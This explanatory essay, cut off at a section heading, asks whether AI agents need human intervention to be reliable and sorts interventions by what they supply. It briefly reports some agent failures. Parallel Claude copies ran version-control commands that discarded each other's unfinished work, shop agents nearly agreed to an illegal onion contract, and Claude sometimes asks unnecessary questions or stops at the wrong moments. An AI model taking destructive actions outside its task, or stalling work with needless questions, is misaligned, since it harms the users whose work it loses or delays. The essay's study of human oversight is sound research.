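# Do AI agents need human intervention to be reliable, and which interventions would better models remove?

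## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. It acts, observes the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes or stops. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, the summary of a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, describes such systems as "executing complex tasks without human intervention". But the people who run agents step in fairly often to supply a missing fact, point out something the agent overlooked, settle a choice or give permission. Whether agents need this help to be reliable is a separate question from which kinds of help better models would make unnecessary, though people often mistakenly treat evidence on the first as an answer to the second.

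### A run in which someone stepped in

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a run from May of that year. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser, and he wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. He used Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, as he discloses, and much of the work ran on an Anthropic model that was not yet public.)

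Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old code should map onto the new language, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide. He tried the procedure on three files, then started it on all 1,448. About two minutes in, one copy of Claude ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in a working folder. Another copy ran the command that restores such changes, and a command that discards them followed. The copies shared a folder, so each command affected the other copies' unfinished work. Giving every copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude edit the standing instructions to ban any version-control command that did not commit one specific file, and the work resumed. Eleven days after the start, the translated program passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform, and Sumner merged it into the main codebase.

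Sumner changed the harness and kept the same model. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and automatic checks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word more narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and lists the tools separately. The wider sense is more useful here because any part of the harness could do what a human would otherwise do.

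Each copy of Claude also had its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Sumner used this for quality control by showing the copies that reviewed code only the changes, and none of the author's reasoning. The separate windows probably also contributed to the collision, since a copy can't allow for another copy's half-finished file unless something in its own window indicates that the file exists. Context windows also limit long runs. In the AI Village, a public project in which more than fifteen agents pursue goals on their own computers, the harness prompts each agent every 40 actions to write down what it wants to keep, and the agent then starts afresh from its notes. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, mentions agents that leave out of their notes the fact that they have a Twitter account and never post again. A person who reminds such an agent about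 the account is restoring information it lost.

Sumner's edit was an intervention, which here means anything a human does after an agent has started that changes what the agent does next. It doesn't matter who began the exchange. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, and the agent pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. An employee who answers has intervened, just like one who interrupts unasked. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary and unplanned change to an automated process, and calls a lasting change a reconfiguration. By that definition, Sumner's ban looks more like a reconfiguration. The distinction matters less for whether agents need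 intervention, because the run had gone wrong and a person acted to correct it, however long the fix lasted.

Reliability is how often an agent achieves the intended result, without unacceptable harm, over repeated runs of a class of tasks. Sumner translated Bun only once, so his account cannot provide a reliability rate. Measuring reliability also requires a definition of success. The translation passed all the tests, but users and developers later found 19 faults it had introduced, which the team has since fixed. A buyer who required no new faults would have counted the run as a failure.

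The clause about harm matters too. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which Claude models ran a small office shop, the agents were ready to agree to a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A staff member then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents were doing well at closing deals, so a test of that alone would have missed the problem.

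### Four meanings of "necessary"

"Agents need human intervention" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each. To distinguish them, let $R_0(a,t)$ be the share of runs in which agent $a$ (the model and its harness) succeeds at task $t$ when nobody intervenes, and let $r$ be the share of successful runs that the user requires.

The modest version is a *current claim* about one agent and one task: $R_0(a,t) < r$. It is refuted if the agent succeeds at or above the required rate over enough unaided runs. The claim has to specify both the agent's unaided success rate and the required rate, since an agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten needs help if the user requires 99% but not if the user requires 80%. The "for now" in the headline of Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) suits a claim of this kind, which can stop being true with the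 next model or the next edit to the harness. Sumner's agents needed him at minute two, but they might not have needed him for that problem if the ban had already been in their instructions. So a human was necessary with the harness he launched, but this hasn't been shown for the harness he ended up with.

A *class claim* extends this to every task of some kind, say every business process: $R_0(a,t) < r$ for all $t$ in the class. It is false if the agent does even one task in the class reliably alone. Usually, though, nobody has specified which tasks belong to the class. If defenders of the claim exclude each counterexample as not really a business process, they make the claim true by definition and therefore uninformative. Davenport, in *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*, argues that agents in business will still make mistakes and will not anticipate everything, so people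 must be able to understand, correct and repair what they do. The premise is plausible, but it more directly supports having somebody on hand than the claim that every process falls below its required rate without help.

The *permanent claim* is that no improvement in capability would remove the need for intervention: $R_0(a,t) < r$ for every agent $a$ that anyone could build. A single agent that did the task reliably without intervention, at any date, would refute the claim for that task. No number of failures by present agents can establish it, so its defenders need to argue that the task requires something greater capability cannot supply. One candidate is an answer to what Anthropic describes as "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". An opponent would have to show that the agent could get the answer another way, for instance from the user's earlier choices.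 If the permanent claim holds for a task, the current claim holds too. The current claim does not imply the permanent one, though many arguments about agents assume it does.

The *legitimacy claim* does not depend on $R_0$. On this view, a person must decide or consent even where the agent would have reached the same result alone. Herrmann holds that humans must be able to veto AI-based decisions, including those of systems such as automated benefit-fraud detection, which might single people out because they hold dual citizenship. No success rate can refute the legitimacy claim. Evidence would count against it if it showed that the people with standing in the matter, including those the decision affects, accept the result without a human's approval, or that the approval was only ever a check for errors.

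The AI Village has an approval rule meant to catch errors. Its agents need permission before they contact strangers, and Binksmith explains that the staff introduced the rule because agents overestimated how valuable their messages would be to recipients. If the agents learned to judge this as well as the staff do, this reason for requiring permission would no longer apply. A different reason would remain if recipients objected to unsolicited messages from machines, however valuable.

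### Intervening and being able to intervene

Suppose an agent needs no help in 99 runs but starts to delete the wrong customer records in the hundredth. People intervene in only 1% of its runs, but if nobody can tell beforehand which run will go wrong, someone has to be able to stop it in all 100. A manager who stopped having someone on standby because interventions were rare would lose the records. If the failure had been a badly formatted table, the manager's decision would have been right. The need for someone on standby depends on how bad the rare failure is and whether a person could catch it in time, and the intervention rate measures neither.

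Oversight means being able to see what an agent does and to intervene, whether or not one does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly distinguishes it from step-by-step approval, describing it as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". A primer from the Social Science Research Council divides effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, visibility into its actions, control over its behaviour, and intervention in time. Visibility is often the hardest to get. At the peak of Sumner's run, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code per minute, too fast for anyone to read. He read the outputs of the process and relied on tests and reviewer agents for the rest. He noticed the clashing commands early because he was watching when they ran.

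A person can also intervene often without having oversight. Someone who answers an agent's questions all day may see little beyond what the agent chose to ask about.

A better model does not by itself give users the ability to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which draws on documented incidents, argues that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's deployment as well as its model. Some of this is ordinary interface design. Herrmann uses the term *intervenability* for a system's proper support for intervention, which includes the option to interrupt and then resume. In his example, truck drivers switch off an automatic braking assistant because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant briefly would serve them better than an off switch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*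 (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that lets the user take over the browser during a task.

Herrmann adds that intervention should stay exceptional. If users routinely have to step in, he thinks it is better to replace or reconfigure the system. That is sensible advice for recurring faults, but it fits less well when the recurring intervention is a decision the user wants to keep making.

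### Where a run begins

Goals and instructions that a person gives before an agent starts are not interventions. Otherwise the question would have a trivial answer, since an agent's goal usually comes from a human. The AI Village makes the same distinction. Its staff send a message to set a goal, usually a new one each week, and Binksmith separately counts the one to four messages they may send afterwards to steer the agents.

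The same words can be an instruction when a task begins and an intervention when someone has to repeat them later. Filip Stappers, a friend of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, gave Claude an open problem about cycles in a directed graph and instructed it to update a progress file after every program it ran. Knuth (2026) reports in *Claude's Cycles* that Stappers had to keep repeating this order. Each repetition was an intervention, although it contained nothing new. Stappers also intervened when he called off a follow-up search that had got stuck.

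In a long project, it is less obvious where a run starts. Sumner launched about 50 automated workflows over the eleven days. If each workflow is a run, the directions he wrote for it are instructions. If the whole translation is one run, every launch after the first is an intervention, which adds dozens to the count for the same work. It makes sense to define a run by the result the user cares about. Sumner wanted a working Bun, so the eleven days count as one run.

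The boundary has a cost. It allows the need for humans to move earlier instead of vanishing. Had Sumner put his ban into the first version of the instructions, the log would show no intervention at minute two, but a person would still have had to know that the ban was needed. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on agents for materials science, builds this into its accounting by writing total human intervention as

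$$H = H_{\rm cap} + H_{\rm run}.$$

$H_{\rm cap}$ covers corrections that people make once and then write into the agent's reusable skills and procedures, and $H_{\rm run}$ covers what people still have to do in every run. As runs accumulate, the one-time work per run shrinks towards zero, but a new kind of task can require more corrections. The number of interventions can therefore fall while people keep doing a steady amount of preparation. Finding out whether better tools remove that work or only move it elsewhere requires measurement.

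### Who needs the answer, and how to get it

A company that deploys agents has to decide how many people should oversee them and what those people should watch for. Developers of models and products have to decide when an agent should stop and ask. Lawmakers face a version of the question too, because requiring a human to approve each action makes sense only if the approval does some good. Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome because it sells agents, advises against such rules and wants regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene.

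To answer this question for a real agent, an evaluator first records the human interventions and sorts them by what each one supplied. The evaluator then tests whether a database, an automatic check or another model could have supplied the same thing, calculates how reliable the agent is without intervention, and checks whether the human improves the result, since that isn't guaranteed. Only then is it worth estimating which interventions better models and tools would remove, and which would remain however capable the agent became.

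## Recording interventions and sorting them by what they supply

An evaluator has to record enough about each intervention to work out what the agent got from it, but people who run agents often only count interventions. Anthropic reports that interventions per session fell among its own staff in the second half of 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether the staff supplied fewer facts, reminders or permissions. The difference matters because a database might replace someone who supplies a fact, and an automatic check might replace someone who supplies a reminder, but neither can give an owner's consent.

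### What to write down

A record of an intervention should include the time, the person's exact words or actions, who began the exchange and what the agent did next. It should also include the information available to the agent at that moment, both what was in its context window and which files, web pages and tools it could easily have consulted. Without this, anyone sorting the interventions later would have to guess what each one supplied. For example, a reminder to an AI Village agent about its Twitter account adds nothing new while the account is still in its context window, but may restore lost information once the agent has started afresh.

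Recording what the agent was about to do also helps. When an agent stops to ask a question, a harness can make it write down which answer it expects and how it would proceed without an answer. If the person's answer matches what the agent wrote, the person only ended the wait.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an entry, which can change the total by a factor of ten. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions by real users on real projects, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output in 45.7%, often with corrections and failure reports. A log of interruptions alone would miss most of this pushback. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds real sessions as repeatable tasks, uses a simulated user who cannot interrupt the agent during a turn, so it counts only corrections made after a turn ends.

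### Four questions, asked in order

For each message in the log, the evaluator asks:

1. Did it contain information that the agent did not have and could not infer or easily look up? Then it was a *fact intervention*. Sumner's ban on certain version-control commands qualifies, at least for copies of Claude whose windows held no sign that other copies shared their folder.
2. Did it direct the agent to information it already had or could easily have looked up? Then it was a *salience intervention*. When Stappers repeated his order to update the progress file, Claude presumably still had the original order.
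3. Did it settle a choice among options the agent already had, or tell the agent to continue or to stop? Then it was a *commitment intervention*, as when Stappers called off the search that had got stuck.
4. If it settled something, did it count because of who sent it? Then it was an *authority intervention*, a special case of commitment. The AI Village staff's permission to contact strangers is an example, since the same words from another agent would not do.

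The order of the questions matters because almost any message also implies that the agent should carry on, so an evaluator who asked about commitment first would put nearly every message in that category. Suppose a manager tells a purchasing agent to use one supplier because the other went bankrupt yesterday. The message settles which supplier to use, but the agent could have decided that alone if it had known about the bankruptcy. If a long message does several of these things, the evaluator should split it and sort the parts.

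The evaluator should state a threshold for "easily", such as one web search or one file the agent can already open. Under a one-search threshold, the staff member's message telling Anthropic's shop agents about the 1958 onion law counts as a reminder, even though it seemed to give them new information. The law is public, and a model trained on a large share of the public internet has probably come across it.

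### How published schemes divide the same events

This sorting is meant to show what would have to replace the human. It is not a standard taxonomy, and researchers with other purposes divide the same events differently.

*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) classifies what can go wrong in a shared plan. Jain wants an AI assistant to keep an explicit record of the premises behind decisions whose goals people dispute and whose results arrive late. A *discrepancy* is a mismatch between what the agreed premises imply and what someone then observes or asserts, if resolving it could change the decision. It is *teleological* if it concerns goals, constraints or priorities, *epistemic* if it concerns beliefs about cause and effect, and *procedural* if it concerns standards of evidence or the rules for committing to an action. The respective repairs are to reframe the goal, investigate the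 belief and negotiate the rule.

In Jain's example, a physics teacher has an assistant produce exercises on Newton's third law for a student, with a target of at least 80% correct answers. The student reaches 85% and the teacher prepares to move on, but in class the student can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite. Jain classes this as a procedural discrepancy, because the accuracy target did not test the understanding the teacher wanted. Under the four questions, the episode would contain two interventions. Telling the assistant what happened in class would supply a fact, since the assistant had only the exercise scores. Deciding to work on explanations before advancing would supply a commitment, and would arguably be an authority intervention too, because the teacher is responsible for the student.

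Jain's types help in deciding how to repair a plan, but not who must repair it. An epistemic discrepancy might call for a test the agent could run itself, or for knowledge only the expert has. Jain reserves goals, evidence standards and final commitments for the expert. This is a design choice in a position paper with no experiment, so it isn't evidence that agents need experts for those things.

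Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, started from observed behaviour instead. They recruited 20 people to do 20 web tasks each with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ten were standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten were the participant's own choice. The agent ran as a browser extension that highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could pause it or take over at any point. On a standard task the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the user 1.6. On a free-choice task the figures were 6.1 and 0.9. (Guo and colleagues also give a total of 1,476 human steps, roughly three times what these averages imply.)

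Participants gave three broad reasons for stepping in: the agent had made an error or got stuck, it had departed from what the user wanted, or the website was too awkward for it to use. Guo and colleagues give no count for each reason, and their category of unmet preferences combines two kinds of intervention that the four questions separate. Some users stepped in because the agent ignored a limit they had stated, such as shoes under $100. They supplied salience, because the limit was already in the instructions. Others had asked for toothpaste and realised only while watching the agent that they cared about the brand. They supplied a fact that the agent could not have found by reading the instructions more closely.

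The four-way sorting doesn't cover some interventions on the awkward websites. Some agents got stuck on a captcha, the puzzle that a site uses to keep out automated visitors, or on a drop-down menu. A user who solves the puzzle or works the menu does part of the agent's work without telling it anything. An evaluator should log such cases separately, because no message to the agent could have replaced the user's action.

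The participants also behaved very differently from one another, even with the same agent and standard tasks. Guo and colleagues grouped them by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they then did, and whether they handed control back. One group hardly ever intervened, while another intervened often and took turns with the agent throughout. An intervention count therefore depends on the user as well as the agent, so a company that compares two agents should have the same people run both.

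The study then tried to predict interventions. At each step $t$, a model had to estimate

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1}),$$

the probability that the user steps in ($y_t = 1$), given the current web page $o_t$, the action the agent proposes $\hat{a}_t$ and the steps so far $\tau_{t-1}$. Users intervened in about 15% of the 251 test steps, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 85.3% of the time. The most accurate model, a version of Google's Gemma that Guo and colleagues trained on their own recordings, was also right 85.3% of the time. It caught 22% of the interventions, and half of its alarms were correct. The improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% that they report is over the same models before training, which did far worse than a constant "no". On their score for timing, which runs from 0 to 1, the trained Gemma reached 0.303 and an untrained Claude 4 Sonnet 0.293.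 Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The result may be weak because the inputs leave out what only the user knows. A web page can't reveal a toothpaste preference the user has never expressed. But the test steps contained only about 37 interventions, and the users' different habits would also have made interventions hard to predict, so the result doesn't show how many of them supplied facts.

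Guo and colleagues also built their trained models into the browser agent, so that it asked for help only when the models predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier one. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier version, and the ratings covered qualities such as effort and sense of control, not task success.

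### One builder's log

Sorting a whole log takes more judgement than sorting single examples. In May 2026 the programmer Yad Konrad had agents write 58 small programs, each reproducing an experiment by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. A lead agent, which was one session of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, divided the work into twelve waves and gave each program to a separate worker agent. The build took about 41 hours, including two overnight gaps of around ten hours each. In *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, Konrad counts 40 prompts that he typed to the lead and 1,026 turns by the lead, or about one prompt for every 26 turns.

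In *How we built 58 numpy stubs in 40 hours*, Konrad explains that his first count of interventions, 192, included 142 reports from worker agents. The lead agent's transcript labels every incoming message as coming from the user, so anyone who counts interventions automatically could make the same mistake.

Konrad sorted the 40 prompts by their effect. He counted 8 that changed the direction of the work, about 10 that asked for a status report, about 5 that reviewed or approved something, and about 17 that were small clarifications or follow-up work.

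| Time (UTC) | What Konrad wrote | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, 23:08 | Set the goal and linked the specification | Nothing: this was the instruction that started the run |
| 7 May, 00:11 | Proposed sending out agents for the remaining waves | Commitment |
| 7 May, 01:31 | Complained that the agents made a branch for each program | Salience or fact |
| 7 May, 02:11 | Told the lead not to rely on him until everything was finished | Authority |
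| 8 May, 13:55 | Told it to finish the remaining work first | Commitment |
| 8 May, 15:21 | Asked why there were still teams of agents | Salience |
| 8 May, 15:42 | Asked about leftover agents, a missing link and whether the work was really done | Salience |
| 8 May, 16:09 | Objected to the author name on the saved changes | Fact or salience |

None of the remaining seven interventions clearly gave the lead a fact about the outside world. The two that may have supplied facts both concerned how Konrad wanted things done. In the *Session Report* published by cybertronai, the group that hosts the project, his objection to the author name includes the remark that the name the agents had used "was for comment only". The objection was a reminder if he had told the lead this earlier, but it supplied a fact about his own wishes if he had assumed it without saying so.

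The questions at 15:21 and 15:42 are easier to classify. Both were reminders, because the lead could have listed the leftover agents, which it had started itself, and checked whether the finished work was still waiting to be merged into the main codebase. Merging needed Konrad's approval, so his explicit instruction to merge, which came afterward, was a separate authority intervention. Reminders didn't always have to come from Konrad. During wave 3, several workers saved their work and stopped without reporting, and the lead noticed and asked one of them for its summary.

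The prompt at 02:11 probably had the largest effect, though it contained very little information. Konrad told the lead to build, audit and post each wave and then start the next. About two hours earlier, he had asked for an audit before the next dispatch, so most of the procedure wasn't new. He added permission to continue without him, which only he could give. Eight more waves followed, containing 38 of the 58 programs.

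It is less certain whether those eight waves ran unaided. Konrad writes that they ran without further user intervention. cybertronai's *Program synthesis with coding agents* makes the narrower claim that the lead received no direction-changing prompt, which leaves room for status checks. Konrad's *Orchestration Map* lists wave 3 as starting at 02:54 and its audit at 12:12. He notes in his *FAQ* that the lead sat idle overnight, but he doesn't explain what restarted it. If a message asking for the status did, that message in effect told the lead to continue and belongs in the log as a commitment. If the lead was already working when he asked, the message was part of his oversight, and its only effect was that the lead wrote a summary.

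### Attention or preference?

The complaint at 01:31 is the hardest to classify. A branch in version control is a separate line of changes, and the agents were publishing one to the project's shared repository for every program they wrote. Konrad called this wrong practice and asked whether there should be one branch per wave. Within seven minutes the lead had deleted the branches and reissued the first program under a branch for its wave. From wave 2 onwards, the workers' branches stayed on Konrad's machine.

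There is a good case for calling this salience. The lead could see its own commands, and many programmers would find dozens of stray branches untidy. Three minutes before the complaint, it had opened a single request to merge all of wave 1, so it could already group work by wave. Konrad suggests that a self-check at the end of each wave might have caught the problem.

But he also grants that the workflow was consistent and not wrong in any narrow sense. Some teams do keep a branch for each piece of work. If nothing in the instructions ruled this out, the lead lacked a fact about how Konrad likes his repository kept, which it would not have learned by checking its own commands.

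A record of what the lead knew at 01:31 would settle how to sort the complaint. In *How to reproduce a build like this*, Konrad prints the description of the agent team, which forbids publishing the workers' branches and calls for one merge request per wave. Konrad's *Patterns observed in this orchestration* dates the team's creation to 23:23 on 6 May, two hours before the complaint. If the printed description is the original, the lead already had the rule and broke it, so the complaint was a reminder. However, Konrad also presents the ban as a result of the complaint, so the printed version is probably a later, tidied one, and the sorting depends on the original wording from 23:23.

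When no record can settle such a case, the evaluator can show the transcript up to that moment to several programmers who don't know the owner and ask what they would change. If most of them object to the branches, the agent probably lacked attention. If they disagree with one another, it probably lacked knowledge of the owner's preference and had no way to get it. The evaluator should leave any remaining cases marked as doubtful in the log, since forcing them into one kind would make the totals look more exact than they are.

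Konrad's counts have other weaknesses. He wrote the prompts, chose the classes and did the sorting himself, after the build had succeeded. cybertronai's earlier report lists only five direction-changing prompts, four of which are among Konrad's later eight. The objection about the author name seems to lie outside the 40, because he redacted it and counts redacted entries separately. The lead also asked him seven questions through a special tool, and he doesn't show which of his classes the answers fall into. His figure of 72 unwanted branches is a projection from six per wave over twelve waves. The 58 programs would have produced fewer than that, and the agents had worked on seven of them when he complained.

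Nobody repeated the build without his prompts, either. Konrad believes the agents would not have made these corrections on their own. This is plausible for the branches, because the auditing agents checked the quality of the programs and not the workflow, but it is mostly a guess for the other prompts. The build was also his second use of the method, after 53 similar programs the week before, so the instructions already contained some corrections that a first build would have required.

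### Why Claude Code stops and why people interrupt it

Much larger samples exist, but with less detail about each case. Anthropic used Claude to analyse 500,000 interruptions by users of Claude Code and 500,000 completed turns, and published the common reasons in February 2026. The last column below applies the four questions to those reasons.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | Likely kind |
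|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Commitment |
| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Fact |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Fact |
| Claude | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Fact and authority |
| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% | Authority |
| User | To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Fact or salience |
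| User | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Commitment |
| User | Had enough help to proceed alone | 7% | Commitment |
| User | Wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Work done by the user |
| User | To change the requirements | 5% | Fact |

Claude's shares are percentages of its stops, and users' shares are percentages of their interruptions, so they can't be added together. The listed reasons cover 92% of the stops and 68% of the interruptions.

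None of Claude's own reasons for stopping is a salience reason, since an agent can hardly ask about something it has overlooked. Anyone who studies only the questions that agents ask will therefore miss most salience interventions and may conclude that people mainly supply facts and decisions. The interruptions are a better place to look, but the largest group in Anthropic's table, at 32%, combines missing context with corrections. That group includes both telling Claude about a server it has no access to, which supplies a fact, and pointing out that it misread an open file, which is a reminder.

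Several other rows could change category once someone reads the sessions behind them. If a choice between two approaches depends on a budget the user never mentioned, the user's answer supplies a fact. A test result is a missing fact only if Claude could not have run the test itself. The evaluator should split the credentials entry, because Claude needs both the password, which is information, and the owner's permission to use it. A changed requirement is an unusual kind of fact, since it may not have existed when the run began.

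Claude also made these classifications. Anthropic's staff merged closely related groups and edited their names, but they could not inspect the underlying sessions by hand because of privacy rules. Claude could have confused facts with reminders in particular. A model that overlooked a file while working might overlook it again when asked why the user interrupted, and then attribute the interruption to missing context. In a related analysis of individual agent actions, Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

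Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This fits the large share of choices and unclear requests among Claude's reasons for stopping. But many of those planning decisions probably came in the opening prompt, which makes them instructions rather than interventions. Claude might also have been able to make some of the decisions that people made. The division of work varied widely between users. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions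 per prompt, compared with about 10 on average.

The same caution applies to Claude's questions, because Claude may ask without needing the answer. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also affect how often it stops. The 35% measures how often Claude stopped to present options, including an unknown number of cases in which either option would have worked or the user picked the one Claude would have chosen anyway. To separate those cases, Anthropic would need a record of what Claude intended to do before each user replied.

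## Testing whether a missing fact needs a human to supply it

In a fact intervention, a person gives an agent information it lacked. Whether only a person could have supplied it depends on where the information was just before the person spoke. It may have been in a record that a tool could reach, in a record closed to the agent, or only in somebody's head, or nobody may have settled the matter yet.

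### Where the missing fact is

Some facts are in records that a tool could reach, but the agent has no such tool or gives up before it finds them. Better search or a connection to the right database removes the need for a person to supply these facts. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had agents repair software faults from reports that a model had stripped of most of their detail. A simulated user had the full report and also knew which files needed changing, which an agent could have worked out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired 60% of the faults for which it got the file locations from the user and 38% of the rest. For its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. This fits the idea that a better model needs less help with facts it can find for itself. The comparison is rough, though, because the models had to question the user but chose what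 to ask about, and these two got the locations for only about a tenth of the faults.

Other facts are in records that the agent can't access, such as a contract in a restricted folder. Anthropic's table lists missing credentials or access among Claude Code's reasons for stopping. A login or a copy of the document removes the need for intervention, and one grant of access from the owner can cover many runs. A more intelligent model shouldn't remove that need, because getting around the restriction would be unauthorized access.

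Only a person knows what they meant, what they like, and their organisation's unwritten practices. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to count "quick pit stops" in a database without defining "quick". If the agent has a memory, the user has to answer only once. If the user used a 25-second cutoff in earlier reports, the agent may be able to infer the answer without asking. A well-chosen question still requires a reply, but one reply can settle several points. Neither memory nor inference helps with a preference that is new and unlike anything the person has done before.

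Sometimes nobody has the answer. Another of Trinh and colleagues' tasks concerns "overcrowded" schools, but neither the request nor the database defines "overcrowded". The simulated user in the experiment knows the definition, but a real education official might never have decided how many pupils are too many. The agent would then find nothing by searching or checking its memory, and a question would at best prompt the official to decide. The reply would look like a fact in the log, but it would be a decision, so the evaluator should test it as a commitment intervention. The official could avoid the interruption by choosing a threshold beforehand, or by letting the agent choose one and state it in the report.

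### Why more intelligence does not always help

Suppose a manager tells an agent to send the accounts to Maria. The company deals with two Marias, one at its auditor and one at its bank, and both are waiting for accounts. Call the two possible jobs $A$ and $B$, and let $E$ be everything the agent can find out, including the wording of the request and the manager's old emails. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

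The last fraction is the odds before the agent looks at any evidence. If the manager would have left the same evidence whichever Maria she meant, the second-to-last fraction equals 1, and the agent's odds don't change. If those odds are even, the agent will pick the right Maria half the time. A more intelligent agent can work out these probabilities more accurately, but it can't make the evidence favour one Maria. If a task contains four independent gaps like this, the agent will guess all four correctly about 6% of the time.

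Intelligence can still help in other ways. A better agent might think of checking the manager's calendar, which adds to $E$ and may break the tie. It might also notice that there are two Marias, prepare both emails and leave them unsent. If a job is quick and harmless, the agent could do both versions, but here that would send the accounts to someone who shouldn't have them.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each require several linked web searches. The researchers created gaps at some steps, usually by replacing a detail that identified one answer with a description that fits several. About a quarter of the 463 gaps are factual errors instead. A simulated user reveals the distinguishing detail if the agent asks about it.

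Tao and colleagues compared nine models on a shared set of 146 gaps. On average, agents got the step right 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Agents that searched a lot before guessing did about as well as agents that guessed immediately, as one would expect if the web couldn't settle which answer the user wanted. The lower figure for repeated searching doesn't show that searching made things worse, because the agents chose their own behaviour and may have searched longest at the hardest gaps.

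### Experiments that withhold facts

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that agents could already do. A model identified removable pieces of each task description, such as a goal, a limit, a data source or some background. The researchers deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the task several times. They called a gap *outcome-critical* if the agents always failed without the information, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. Testing agents this way is better than asking people what an agent should be able to infer, since people can easily be wrong about that. The final set has 285 tasks, with gaps of all three types.

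Trinh and colleagues used stricter criteria. They put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks, and rejected any gap an agent could fill by guessing or searching its environment. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask anyone, and if at least one model did well when given all the missing information. Both studies come from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

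The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts. That is a generous measure, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of three isn't reliable.

| Study and type of task | Model | Full information | Information withheld | User available to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | At most 5%, by design | 39.3% |
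| Trinh and colleagues, databases | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | At most 5%, by design | 17.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | At most 5%, by design | 9.4% |
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

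How far success falls when information is missing depends heavily on how the researchers chose the gaps. Pu and colleagues deliberately gave half of their tool-use tasks outcome-critical gaps, so a company can't use these figures to estimate how often its own agents will lack an essential fact.

The last column shows that most agents recovered only part of the performance they had lost, even though the simulated user had the missing information. On the tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 lost 53 percentage points and recovered 31, and in about a quarter of its runs it never asked anything. GPT-5.2 recovered fully on coding, though its score with full information comes from 75 original tasks and its other scores come from 100 altered versions of those tasks. On DiscoBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly answered 40.8% of the questions correctly with a user available, and 81.0% once Tao and colleagues had removed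 the ambiguity.

How much a user helped also depended on the type of information missing. Without a user to ask, Opus 4.5 passed 92% of the tool-use tasks that were missing background, such as who should receive a message, and adding a user didn't improve that. It passed only 37% of the tasks that were missing a limit or a rule, and adding a user raised that by 41 points. The group with missing background is small, apparently a dozen tasks, but the difference is plausible because an agent can often infer background from the rest of the task and can seldom infer an arbitrary number.

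In all of these experiments, a model plays the user and answers correctly when the agent asks about the right thing. Real people are less dependable, so asking them probably helps somewhat less.

### Do stronger models ask, or do they guess?

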